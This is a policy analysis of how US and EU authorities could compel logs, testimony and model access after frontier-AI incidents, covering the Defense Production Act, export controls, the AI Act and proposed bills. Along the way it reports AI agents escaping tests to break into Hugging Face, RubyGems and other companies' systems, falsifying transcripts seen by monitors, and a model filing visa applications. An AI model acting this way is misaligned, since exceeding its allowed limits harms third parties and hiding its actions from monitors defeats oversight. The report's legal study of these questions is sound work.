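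Requiring every developer to report the same events also makes companies easier to compare. The California Legislature found that the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. Under a common duty, a developer that reports nothing has either had no such events or violated the duty.

Reporting deadlines only work if companies look for incidents, since every deadline in the table runs from when the company learns something. No deadline would have started running in the months before Anthropic noticed its models' break-ins. The EU Code handles this problem better than the state laws do. Its signatories must keep track of incidents, review sources such as police reports, news coverage and incident databases, and make it easier for users and others to report problems. SB 53 requires large developers to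 publish and follow procedures for identifying incidents, but lets them decide what those procedures contain.

The states let members of the public file reports, so a victim such as Hugging Face could give its own account. Officials must review developers' reports but only "may" review those from the public.

The main weakness of the state laws is that a serious break-in or a theft of weights may never become reportable, and shorter deadlines would do little to fix that. If the laws dropped the injury requirement for stolen weights and loss of control, companies would have to report many more of the events that officials need to hear about early. They would also have to report more minor events, and New York's office would need more staff to read the reports.

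## What can US authorities already demand under general emergency and security law?

Section 705 of the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, already lets the president order companies to hand over records, admit inspectors and testify under oath, without waiting for them to report an incident. Congress did not write it with AI in mind, and lawyers disagree about how far it applies to AI developers. Laws on economic emergencies and exports give the government narrower powers to demand information. But when the government became alarmed about a frontier model in June 2026, it restricted the model first and got much of its information about the model afterwards.

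### What section 705 allows

The Defense Production Act lets the president steer industry towards national defence, for example by making a company fill government orders before private ones. Section 705 lets the president obtain the information needed to do that "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", which covers both a standing rule for a whole industry and a single demand to one company. The power applies to "any person", so officials could also demand information from a cloud provider that holds telemetry or a victim with records of an attack.

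| Demand | What section 705 allows | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Incident report | Officials can require reports | Without a standing rule, they must know enough to ask |
| Existing records | Officials can inspect records and order a company to keep them | An order to keep logs cannot recover deleted ones |
| Evaluation results | Officials can obtain information, which would include past results | The text does not expressly let them order a new test |
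| Access to the model | Officials can inspect "premises or property" | It is unclear whether inspecting a model includes running it |
| Testimony | Officials can question people under oath | Anyone under subpoena can bring a lawyer and record the testimony |

The president does not have to declare an emergency first. The main limit is that the information must be "necessary or appropriate" to administer or enforce the Act. The president must also issue regulations ensuring that officials use the power only after a competent authority has defined the scope and purpose of the inquiry, and only if no government agency already has adequate data. A company that had given its test results to CAISI might therefore argue that officials should ask CAISI for them.

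If a company defies a subpoena, the government can ask a federal court to order compliance, and the court can punish further refusal as contempt. Anyone who wilfully disobeys section 705 also risks a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both. The fine is trivial for a frontier developer, but an executive would take the prison term seriously.

The section also protects companies. If a company asks for confidential treatment, officials cannot publish what it provides unless the president decides that secrecy would harm national defence. An official who wilfully breaks this rule faces the same penalties as a company that refuses to answer. A company can also keep its original records on its premises by sending a certified copy. This is sensible for ledgers, but it does little to protect model weights, because anyone who steals the copy can run the model.

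### The 2023 order on large models

President Biden used the Act to collect information from AI developers in Executive Order 14110, which he signed in October 2023. The order told the Commerce Department to require reports from companies that were developing, or intended to develop, "dual-use foundation models", meaning powerful general-purpose models that could threaten security. LawAI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a 2024 memo from the Institute for Law & AI, lists what companies had to report:

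- how they were training these models, and how they protected the training from interference
- who owned and held the weights, and how they protected them
- how the models performed in red-teaming, which means tests by people trying to make a model misbehave

The order did not cite a specific part of the Act, but LawAI concludes that it relied mainly on section 705. The Commerce Department said on social media that it had begun requiring the information by late January 2024. When the memo came out, the department had published no rule or further details, so outsiders could not tell how much information it was receiving.

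The 2023 order was an unusual use of section 705. The department had mostly used the power to survey industries that matter to defence, and it had last surveyed the AI sector in 1994. Each survey described an industry at one moment, whereas the order demanded reports "on an ongoing basis". In 1992 President George H.W. Bush objected even to the surveys, saying that collecting such data in peacetime would "intrude inappropriately" into the lives of people who own and work in businesses.

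President Trump rescinded the order in 2025, which ended the reporting requirement but left section 705 unchanged. A president could issue a similar order without waiting for Congress, as long as the Act remained in force.

### Is the Act still in force?

The Defense Production Act was in force at the start of December 2026 but was due to expire on 11 December unless Congress renewed it. The stopgap spending bill in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) had postponed the expiry from 30 September. GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reports that the bill passed the Senate 90 to 6 and the House 370 to 48, and became law in early September. The administration was still using the Act in October to boost fuel production, according to CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act*.

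Congress usually renews the Act. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) counts at least 53 renewals since 1950. But Congress sometimes misses the deadline, and most of the Act lapsed in October and November 2025.

It is unclear whether officials could use section 705 during a lapse. Under the section's own text, the power continues for two years after the Act ends. But according to a note in the U.S. Code, the Act's general expiry clause also ends section 705, and the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) does not list the section among the provisions exempt from that clause. A company subpoenaed during a lapse could therefore argue for delay, and delay alone might keep officials from obtaining logs that are due to be deleted soon.

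A House bill, the DPA Modernization Act, would extend the Defense Production Act to September 2031 and raise the maximum fine under section 705 to $100,000. It would also bar the president from using information collected under the section to obtain sensitive personal information, such as details that could cause someone substantial embarrassment if disclosed. Chatbot logs contain many such details, so a developer might cite this clause to resist a demand for them. A House committee approved the bill 41 to 0 in April, but nobody had introduced a Senate version by mid-August.

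### Does it reach AI developers?

The argument that section 705 of the Defense Production Act covers AI rests on Congress's broad definition of "national defense", which includes homeland security, emergency preparedness, and the protection and restoration of critical infrastructure. LawAI argues that section 705 could in theory support a wide range of efforts to track the development of AI models and the hardware behind them. Critics of the 2023 executive order said that the Act concerns production rather than restriction, and that AI was not a national emergency. LawAI calls both objections legally dubious but concedes that the order's use of section 705 raised possible problems of executive overreach.

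Ball and Frazier (2026), in *Kicking the Tires*, reply that vetting commercial models has too little connection to defence supply, or to any specific defence effort, for the government to make companies submit their models. They were writing in May, when the Trump administration was considering a system to review models before release. They accept that section 705 allows inspections and testimony, but say its purpose is to find weak points in the supply chains the country would need in a war. In their view, this part of the Act helps officials administer the rest and does not grant expansive powers of its own.

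Their argument is convincing against a standing rule that every new model must go to the government for testing, but much weaker against a demand for records after an attack. If an AI agent had shut down part of the electricity grid, officials could say that they needed its logs to protect and restore critical infrastructure, which the Act includes in its definition of national defence. The July attack on Hugging Face would be a harder case, because the government would have to explain why administering a law about defence production required knowing what OpenAI's agents had done there.

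No company had challenged the 2023 order in court when LawAI wrote, and the order's repeal removed the most obvious occasion for a ruling. If officials used section 705 in an AI crisis, they might therefore have to argue about its scope and answer any constitutional objections during the crisis.

### Economic emergencies and exports

Once the president declares a national emergency over a threat that comes wholly or substantially from abroad, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president block or regulate transactions that involve foreign interests. While using those powers, the president can require anyone to keep full records of a transaction and to give complete information about it under oath, whether before, during or after the transaction. The president can also demand contracts, letters and other papers.

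These powers would be useful if foreign hackers stole a model's weights or a foreign group rented American computers to train a dangerous model. To address the second case, the 2023 order directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud providers to report foreign customers who trained certain large models. The powers would be much less useful if an American developer's agent escaped by itself, because there would be no obvious foreign source of the threat. LawAI lists the economic powers law among the more promising options for overseeing AI, but Ball and Frazier think that using it to review American companies' models would stretch the law further than courts would probably accept.

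The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department enforce export rules by obtaining books, records and other information from anyone subject to the Act, and by subpoenaing documents and testimony. The department's regulations require exporters to keep records of their transactions for five years. Those records might show who bought access to a model, but probably not what the model did.

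LawAI explains that an "export" under US export law can include showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States. The department can also require a licence for a particular export by sending the company an "is informed" letter, without writing a new rule for the whole industry. But the regulations generally do not cover software that anyone can freely download, so they would be of little help with a model whose developer had already published the weights.

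### The June restriction on Anthropic

The Commerce Department's order to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was an export control. The law firm HSF Kramer describes it as the first use of export controls to restrict foreign access to frontier AI models. Earlier controls mostly covered chips and other computing hardware.

According to HSF Kramer, shortly after the president's 2 June order on voluntary testing, Anthropic had already given officials a preview before release and worked with them to reduce the risks. On 12 June, within days of Fable 5's public release, the department imposed the restriction and gave the company 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic responded by disabling both models for everyone.

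On 26 June the department let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to a limited set of vetted users, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. The models had been offline worldwide for 18 days, according to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026), although some users had regained Mythos 5 before the end. Anthropic negotiated rather than sued, but one of its customers, a legal technology company called Legion with staff in Canada, sued the government over the loss of access. Anthropic also changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect users' citizenship and nationality, which would make a narrower restriction easier to apply next time.

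Anthropic promised the government early access to certain new models. It is unclear whether officials demanded this in return for lifting the controls, but Anthropic badly needed its two best models back, and only the government could allow that. Either way, the government obtained this access by bargaining over a restriction.

The government could have first demanded information under section 705, a power presidents have delegated to the Commerce Department, which also issued the export order. Officials could have demanded the customer records that would show whether anyone had used the bypass to do harm, and left both models running while they checked. The department might have had to defend that demand in court, and if the bypass was as dangerous as officials feared, attackers could have kept using it in the meantime.

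The bargain gave the government early access to future models, which section 705 might not have provided, since such access is close to what Ball and Frazier think the Act cannot compel. But the government gained less than it might seem, because Anthropic had shown officials this model before release without any restriction. The burden fell on every user of the two models, almost none of whom had any connection to the bypass.

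Bargaining also lacks the protections that section 705 gives companies. Officials do not have to define the scope of their inquiry, and no court has to approve a demand before a company complies. Bargaining may also reduce the information that reaches the government, because a developer that discovers a bypass in its own model now has a reason to keep quiet about it.

The threat of a restriction is most powerful when a company could lose a product it sells. The prototype mainly responsible for the July attack had no customers, so restricting it would not have put the same commercial pressure on OpenAI. An export order might still have disrupted the company's research by locking out any staff who were foreign nationals.

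### The threat in October

In October 2026 the White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told AI companies to report and immediately fix any rogue behaviour by their products. An Anthropic model prompted the instruction by submitting visa applications during testing, according to a State Department spokesman cited in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). The task force warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The instruction goes well beyond the state laws, which would probably not require a report about visa applications that injured nobody.

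Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, is a vice chair of the task force and is responsible for how AI companies report incidents to the government. In an interview described in *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* (Stan, 2026), he said that export controls were an appropriate way to deal with companies that refused to cooperate. He cited past limits on exporting encryption and on foreign nationals' use of a technology, and said that the executive branch had many other tools, including enforcement by the Justice Department.

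Michael offered the June episode as proof that the government would act. In his account, officials found out that someone had bypassed the model's safeguards, Anthropic refused to withdraw it, and the company was under export controls within two hours. HSF Kramer reports no refusal and stresses that Anthropic cooperated before the release. The disagreement affects how other companies will understand the threat. If Michael is right, a company can avoid a restriction by doing what officials ask. But if HSF Kramer's account is more accurate, Anthropic lost access to its model even though it had shown it to the government and worked with officials on the risks, so other developers could not count on openness to protect them.

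## What can the European Commission compel under the AI Act?

The European Commission can require a frontier developer to hand over documents, answer written questions and open a model to inspection, and it can fine a company that refuses. EU lawmakers wrote these powers for general-purpose AI, whereas American officials have to rely on laws about defence production or exports. The Commission has held the powers since 2 August 2026 and first used them later that month. But its most pressing questions, to OpenAI and Anthropic, concern incidents during testing, and lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers testing before release.

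### From a first question to a fine

The European Commission's AI Act Service Desk website gives the current wording of the four articles that set out the procedure: Article 91 on requests for information, Article 92 on evaluations, Article 93 on corrective measures and Article 101 on fines.

| Power | When the Commission can use it | What it must tell the company |
|---|---|---|
| Request for information (Article 91) | It needs the information to assess whether the company complies with the Act | Legal basis, purpose, information required, deadline, and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers |
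| Evaluation of a model (Article 92) | The information it has is insufficient to assess compliance, or it is investigating a systemic risk to the EU | Legal basis, purpose, reasons, deadline, and the fines for refusing access |
| Corrective measures (Article 93) | The measure is "necessary and appropriate" | The article lists nothing |
| Fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Article 101) | The company intentionally or negligently broke the Act, gave false or incomplete information, or refused a request for information, access or corrective measures | Its preliminary findings, with a chance to respond |

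An information request under Article 91 is the easiest of these powers to use. The Commission needs no court order and does not have to show that an incident has happened. It can ask for the documents the Act already requires developers to produce, and for any other information it needs to assess compliance. This should usually cover logs and evaluation results, though the article mentions neither. The main gap is that only the model's provider has to answer, whereas section 705 of the Defense Production Act also reaches cloud providers and victims.

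A company's lawyers can write the reply, but the company remains responsible if the reply is incomplete or misleading. The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company before sending a request, but it is not required to, so it could skip this step in a crisis.

The Commission's scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts can prompt a request for information too. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, a third of the members can authorise the panel to seek information from a company, though the AI Office may refuse. The panel can also vote by simple majority to issue a formal alert about a model.

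Before evaluating a model, the AI Office must consult the AI Board, which represents the member states, but it does not need the Board's consent. If the aim is to check compliance, the Office must also have found the company's information insufficient. This condition does not apply when the Office is investigating a systemic risk. Such an investigation would typically follow an alert from the panel, but the Act does not require an alert. The Office can conduct the evaluation itself, or the Commission can appoint independent experts, including members of the panel, to do it.

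Article 93 lets the Commission tell a company to restrict a model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it. It can also tell the company to reduce a systemic risk, but only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". The article sets no such condition for a restriction, so the Commission could in principle tell a company to restrict a model it had never examined. A company can also offer commitments to reduce a risk, which might include keeping logs for longer, and the Commission can then make them binding.

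Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a company for withholding information even if the company broke no other rule. The Court of Justice of the European Union can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

These powers will not apply until August 2027 to models that were on the market before August 2025, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*. Few of those models are still near the frontier, so the delay probably matters little in a crisis.

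### How much access, and to whom?

Article 92 mentions only access through application programming interfaces (APIs), which let other software use a model, or through "further appropriate technical means", including source code. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the details. The rules took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

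They let the Commission ask for model weights, access to the computers that host the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while someone is using it. Evaluators can receive every level of access the company gives its own employees. The Commission can also set minimum speeds, so a company could not grant access but make the model too slow to test. On paper, this is deeper access than METR and Redwood had when they studied the Hugging Face attack.

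The Commission can also make a company switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do, but only as far as the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality require. This keeps the test questions secret from the developer, but access records also help a company notice theft. When the rules were in draft, CCIA Europe (2026), a trade association for technology companies, asked for better protection of model security.

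The independence rules could make it hard to find evaluators. Before appointing an expert, the Commission must consider the expert's contracts with AI companies over at least the previous 12 months. Many people who know frontier models best work with the developers. It is unclear how the Commission would treat the free access to OpenAI's models that METR and Redwood used in their investigation. Members of the scientific panel are the quickest to appoint, because the Commission can choose them without a further call for applicants.

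Neither the four articles nor the implementing rules give the Commission the power to interview staff. The law firm Orrick (2024) contrasted the AI Act with the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act, two other EU laws under which the Commission can conduct interviews, take statements and carry out inspections. Orrick noted an exception for when the Commission acts as a market surveillance authority, the kind of body that checks products on sale. That role would be poorly suited to an accident involving an unreleased model.

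The lack of a power to interview employees is a serious weakness. The Commission could ask OpenAI in writing why its on-call staff advised in June that the cybersecurity test did not need to stop, but OpenAI's lawyers could write the answer. Under these powers, the Commission could not ask the employees directly why they gave that advice or whether anyone had disagreed.

The rules set no standard deadline for providing information or access. The Commission sets one in each case, taking account of the company's right to be heard and the need to proceed with the investigation. If a company asks for more time, the Commission must consider whether the delay would harm its work. The only relevant fixed period comes near the end of the process, when a company has at least 21 days to respond to preliminary findings.

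### The first requests

The Commission first used Article 91 in the last week of August 2026, and journalists gave conflicting accounts of what it had asked. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) describes requests to more than 30 companies. *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (The Star, 2026) reports a Commission spokesman's statement that the questions were mostly about safety and copyright. Neither article makes clear whether the Commission asked every company about both subjects.

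Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, gave the clearest explanation of the Commission's requests in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission had sent security questions to some developers of the most advanced models, and had left out others because it was already in close contact with them. Separately, it had sent copyright questions to more than 30 companies that had either not published the required summary of their training data or not answered informal questions about copyright. The Commission has not named the companies that received the security questions or said how many there were.

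The security questions covered how developers stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model after release. Virkkunen told a special meeting of the scientific panel on 9 October that the questions also covered whether models run in environments that they cannot break out of, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The European Commission had called the meeting to discuss incidents in which developers had lost control of models.

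By then the Commission had also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about their own incidents. The German news agency dpa-AFX reported the requests the same day in *KI-Angriffe* (2026). Both companies had already volunteered documents, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient, according to the Euronews report that Constantin summarises. The Commission wanted more detail about the break-ins and asked whether they had affected any organisations in the EU. OpenAI had already published its technical report, so the Commission's judgement is good evidence that a company can disclose a great deal and still leave out what a regulator needs.

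On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. The investigations could begin in December or slip to January, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. A Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had only sent requests for information and was still assessing the replies. As of 6 December, the Commission had not announced an investigation.

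Under the implementing rules, the Commission can demand information and evaluate models before it opens formal proceedings. If the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic are inadequate, it could therefore ask for access to their models now. A formal investigation would bring the Commission closer to imposing a fine, but would not help it find out more.

The Commission may also need to question companies about incidents they have not reported. In *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, Soares (2026) writes that the Commission has acknowledged one such case at OpenAI. In May, OpenAI's models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a software distribution service, and the company did not file the report the Act required. In September, Google disclosed that a Gemini model had got into three companies' systems during a cybersecurity test, but the investigations Bloomberg described would cover only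 OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Does the Act cover testing before release?

The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 101 Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". Article 2 also excludes research, testing and development before release, but not testing in real-world conditions. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presented the October requests as a test of whether the Act applies to a model that escapes from research or testing.

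The argument against the Commission is that the Act does not cover a model until the company releases it. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is product legislation, built around the moment when a company places something on the market. OpenAI could add that it never intended to release the prototype mainly responsible for the July attack. On this reading, the attack might break other laws, such as those against hacking, but the AI Office would have no authority over the model.

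The Commission says that a developer's duty to assess and reduce a model's systemic risks applies "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". This makes practical sense because some of the gravest risks, including loss of control and theft of the weights, can arise before a model has any customers. If the duty began only on release, a developer could ignore those risks during the months when no one else could see them. Stanciuc reports that people familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg the July incidents could count as failures of risk assessment during internal research.

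The exception for real-world testing gives the Commission another argument, since Hugging Face's servers were part of the real world. But the phrase seems to describe a trial that a company deliberately conducts outside the laboratory, and OpenAI and Anthropic both believed that their tests were cut off from the internet. It would be odd for an accident to turn a laboratory test into a real-world trial, but just as odd to let a company rely on the exemption because its containment had failed.

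The Commission's case is strongest for a model that was already on the EU market when it broke into someone's systems. The exemption covers work before release, and testing the model later does not restore it. The Commission's case is weakest for a prototype that will never have customers, because even a duty that lasts for a model's whole life seems to rest on the assumption that the model will eventually reach the market.

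The Commission may have a stronger case for requesting information about the prototype than for evaluating it. OpenAI sells other general-purpose models in Europe, and the Commission can request any information it needs to assess whether the company complies with the Act for those models. If a released model shares training methods or safeguards with the prototype, officials could argue that they need the July logs to judge the released model's risks. An evaluation of the prototype would be harder to justify, because Article 92 allows access only to general-purpose models, and the prototype may not legally be one.

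Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, suggested to Soares that regulators examine whether companies have kept their commitments under the EU's code of practice. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the code and promised to reassess risks after serious incidents. Officials would then have specific promises to check, but a company could object that the code does not apply to a model in testing.

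If a company challenged a fine, the Court of Justice would make the final ruling, which could take years. Until then, a company would have a respectable legal argument for withholding its records during a crisis.

### How soon could the Commission get logs or model access?

The AI Act has no separate procedure for obtaining information in an emergency, so any estimate of how quickly the Commission could get it has to be based on the ordinary rules. The Commission could send a request the day after it learned of an incident and give the company three working days to reply. If the company cooperated, officials could have logs within about a week.

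Access to a model would take longer, because the AI Office would have to consult the Board, specify the technical means of access and perhaps appoint experts. If it wanted access to investigate a systemic risk and used its own staff or members of the panel, two to four weeks seems realistic. If it wanted to check compliance, it would first have to request information, wait for the answers and find them insufficient, which could easily add another month.

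The Commission has moved much more slowly so far. Its specific questions to OpenAI became public 80 days after the company disclosed the Hugging Face attack, and 68 days after the Commission's powers began. Eight weeks later it was still assessing the answers. The attack was over by then, so officials had less reason to hurry than in a continuing crisis. But a company that deletes records after 30 days would have deleted them long before the questions arrived.

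The Commission has no express power to prevent this, as neither the four articles nor the implementing rules mention an order to preserve logs or weights. Officials would have to demand a copy quickly or persuade the company to keep the originals. Under the implementing rules, a company might send information in real time through an API, which could give officials continuous telemetry during an incident. The rules allow the Commission to set the method and duration of such sharing, but someone would still have to build the connection.

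The rules also contain one provision for urgent cases, which lets the Commission order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. There must be a risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests, but the Commission needs only a preliminary finding that the company has broken the Act. An order to preserve evidence might qualify, though the rules do not mention one. A company could object that none of the four articles provides for interim measures and that the Commission cannot give itself a new power through procedural rules.

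Staffing may limit the Commission more than the law does. Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that about 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. After an incident like the July attack, those 40 would have to read tens of thousands of transcripts while supervising every other frontier developer. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, told Soares that the office already has the legal powers but needs political backing, resources and technical expertise to act immediately.

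### What if a company outside the EU refuses?

A foreign company that places models on the EU market is subject to the AI Act and must appoint a representative in the EU. Article 91 requires the company or its representative to supply the information the Commission requests. However, the representative might not have the logs, and the Commission cannot use these articles to search the company's offices or have an executive jailed for contempt.

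The Commission enforces its requests mainly through fines. A company with a worldwide turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million for refusing to hand over its logs, far more than the $10,000 maximum under section 705. But a fine would come too late to help in a crisis. Euractiv reports that if a company ignores a request, the Commission can send another, after which the company risks a fine. If each request allowed ten days, and the company then had 21 days to respond to preliminary findings, at least 41 days would pass before a fine, even if officials needed no time to draft anything. Article 101 mentions "periodic penalty payments", which normally grow each day that a company refuses, but it grants only the power to impose fines.

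The Commission could put more immediate pressure on a company by restricting its models in the EU. This would also harm uninvolved customers, as the American export controls in June did, and the threat would put little pressure on a company over a model that it does not sell. Pandit warned that a company can say that it has shut down the model and is using a different one.

A company that sells little in Europe could leave the market, and the Commission might then struggle to collect a fine. The Commission also could not seize logs from a server in California. American officials would have to obtain them under US law and agree to share them.

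## What emergency information powers have been proposed in the United States and Britain?

On 23 July 2026, members of the U.S. House of Representatives introduced two bills that would help federal officials find out what happened in a serious AI incident. The AI Kill Switch Act would let officials demand documents and testimony. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would instead give them reports from companies and government-licensed private assessors. Each bill has gaps that would have mattered after the July attack on Hugging Face.

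Neither bill is law. In late November the AI Kill Switch Act was in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected caucus chair, wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors for the FRONTIER Act, which the House referred to two committees the day it was introduced. Both bills will lapse unless Congress passes them before its term ends on 3 January 2027, though members could reintroduce them.

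| | AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) |
|---|---|---|
| Who would hold the powers | Department of Homeland Security | Department of Commerce |
| Companies covered | Those that offer customers an AI system that cost over $100 million in computing to develop, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year | Those that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, with extra duties for larger companies |
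| First incident report | 15 days after the company becomes aware of the incident | 72 hours after the company has facts that support a reasonable belief |
| Records and testimony | Subpoena | No subpoena, but officials can obtain private assessors' reports and supporting materials |
| Preservation | Weights and telemetry, after a stop order | Assessment reports and supporting materials, for five years |
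| Inspection | Government audit or on-site inspection, to verify that a company obeyed a stop order | Private assessment, which officials can require after an incident |
| Maximum fine for breaking the information duties | $2 million a day | $1 million a day |

### Subpoenas under the AI Kill Switch Act

The subpoena clause in the AI Kill Switch Act would let the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the director of the department's cybersecurity agency, require sworn testimony and documents. It does not limit these demands to the companies the rest of the bill regulates. On its face, the Secretary could question an engineer, demand telemetry from a cloud provider, or obtain a victim's records.

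The subpoena power applies only "with respect to this section", so a recipient could object that a subpoena had nothing to do with the matters the bill covers. But those matters include whether an incident has occurred and whether a company can shut its systems down, so officials could justify a wide range of questions. This would be easier than justifying questions under section 705 of the Defense Production Act, which officials have to connect to national defence.

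A demand for documents would normally cover stored logs and past test results. It would not let officials run the model or order a new test. Officials could learn what an AI agent had done and what staff had known about it, but they would need the company's cooperation to reproduce the behaviour.

The bill does not specify how officials would enforce a subpoena. If refusing one counts as a violation of the section, the Secretary could fine a covered company up to $2 million for each day of refusal, far more than section 705 allows. The company would first get notice and a hearing, which would delay the fine. The Secretary could not fine a cloud provider that fell outside the bill's definition of a covered company, and would probably have to ask the attorney general to enforce the subpoena in court.

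A violation that is trivial or results from a technical defect does not count if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. This grace period is reasonable for a missing form, but in a crisis a company might describe an incomplete set of logs as a technical defect and take most of a month to supply the rest.

The bill's inspection power is narrower than its subpoena power. Once a company confirms that it has obeyed a stop order, the department must verify compliance through an audit, telemetry, an on-site inspection or another forensic review. Inspectors checking at a data centre that a model was off would have no express authority under this clause to investigate why it had misbehaved. A company that never sent a confirmation would not trigger the inspection requirement, though it would face a fine of up to $20 million a day.

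### Reports and private assessors under the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to receive incident reports. These reports would need to contain about as much information as the states' short forms. As in New York, officials could require more by regulation, including logs, but they would have to write the rule before a crisis.

Under the Act, loss of control of a model or theft of its weights is a critical safety incident even if nobody is hurt. Unlike the states, the federal government could seek fines from a frontier developer of any size that failed to report such an incident.

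Most of the deeper information would come from independent verification organisations, the private assessors that the Under Secretary would license. Each "very large" developer would have to hire one. A developer is very large if, together with its affiliates, it earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over the previous 36 months. The assessor could see unredacted records, examine systems and talk to staff, including about models that the developer uses only internally.

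Officials would receive this information in several ways:

- The assessor must send a report to the government at least every six months, at the same time as it sends one to the company.
- If new information invalidates an earlier finding that the company was managing its risks acceptably, the assessor must send a further report within seven days of reaching that conclusion.
- The Under Secretary can require an extra assessment at any time, for example after a critical safety incident.
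- If the assessor decides that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

The Under Secretary and the attorney general could also ask for the unredacted report and its supporting materials. This is the closest the bill comes to a power to demand logs. Officials could obtain an agent's transcripts if the assessor had relied on them. The clause would not cover transcripts the assessor had never requested, and the bill gives officials no power to subpoena them.

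An assessor that already worked inside a company would have a considerable advantage in a crisis because, unlike METR and Redwood's researchers at OpenAI, it would already know the company's systems and have a legal right to see the relevant records. It would have to report any material limit on its access, so officials would at least know where the company had withheld something.

The assessor's independence is less certain, because the company chooses whom to hire. The bill leaves the detailed rules on conflicts of interest to the Under Secretary. It also protects assessors from almost all lawsuits over catastrophic harm. Assessors still have a strong reason to document problems, because they can lose their licence if a model they verified turns out to lack adequate safeguards, unless they had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient remedy that the company failed to carry out.

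Even if Congress passed the bill in December 2026, the companies' regular duty to retain an assessor might not begin until mid-2028. Commerce would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and the duty would begin one year after the department licensed the first assessor with capacity to take on the work. Homeland Security could use its subpoena power much sooner, because the clause that grants it does not depend on any rule.

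### Would the Kill Switch Act have covered the July attack?

The AI Kill Switch Act excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing" from its definition of an incident. Broadband Breakfast points out that the attack on Hugging Face began inside such a test. OpenAI could therefore argue that it had nothing to report and that the Secretary had no authority to issue a stop order.

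The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and OpenAI's environment was no longer controlled once the agents got out. But the bill does not define "other structured testing" or expressly require it to be controlled. OpenAI's evaluation was structured, since it had set tasks and an automated scorer.

The break-in is better read as happening outside the test, because OpenAI's evaluation did not include Hugging Face's servers and Hugging Face's staff had not agreed to take part. The exclusion seems intended to let developers provoke bad behaviour in a laboratory without reporting every result to the government. Applying it to a real attack on another company would defeat the purpose of the bill. It is less clear whether the agents' falsified transcripts would count as concealment from a monitoring system, because the agents may have falsified them entirely within the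 test.

The drafters probably did not have this attack in mind. Lieu introduced the bill two days after OpenAI revealed its role, but the draft on his website is dated 13 July, the last day of the attack and a week before OpenAI knew its agents were responsible. Congress could remove most of the doubt by limiting the exclusion to behaviour that stays inside the test environment. The department could not make this change itself, because the bill lets it update the definitions of covered companies and covered technology but not the definition of an incident.

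If OpenAI's reading prevailed, the department would lose the 15-day report, the preservation duty and the inspection, but keep the subpoena. Officials could have issued one on 21 July, when OpenAI announced its role, partly to find out whether the test exclusion applied. They could also have asked for the agents' transcripts and records of any earlier warnings.

### A model that never leaves the company

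It is also unclear whether the AI Kill Switch Act would cover the internal prototype mainly responsible for the attack. The Act defines "covered technology" as any AI system that cost more than $100 million in computing to develop, whether or not anyone outside the company uses it. But its definition of a "covered entity" includes only companies that offer the technology to others. Broadband Breakfast describes covered systems as those that a company offers to third parties.

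On one reading, OpenAI is a covered entity because of the models it sells, and has duties for all its expensive models, including prototypes. On the other, a company is covered only for a technology that it offers to customers and that itself earned $500 million in the previous year. The narrow reading would produce strange results. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, so the model earned nothing in 2025 and would have been exempt for at least the rest of 2026, when officials were most worried about it.

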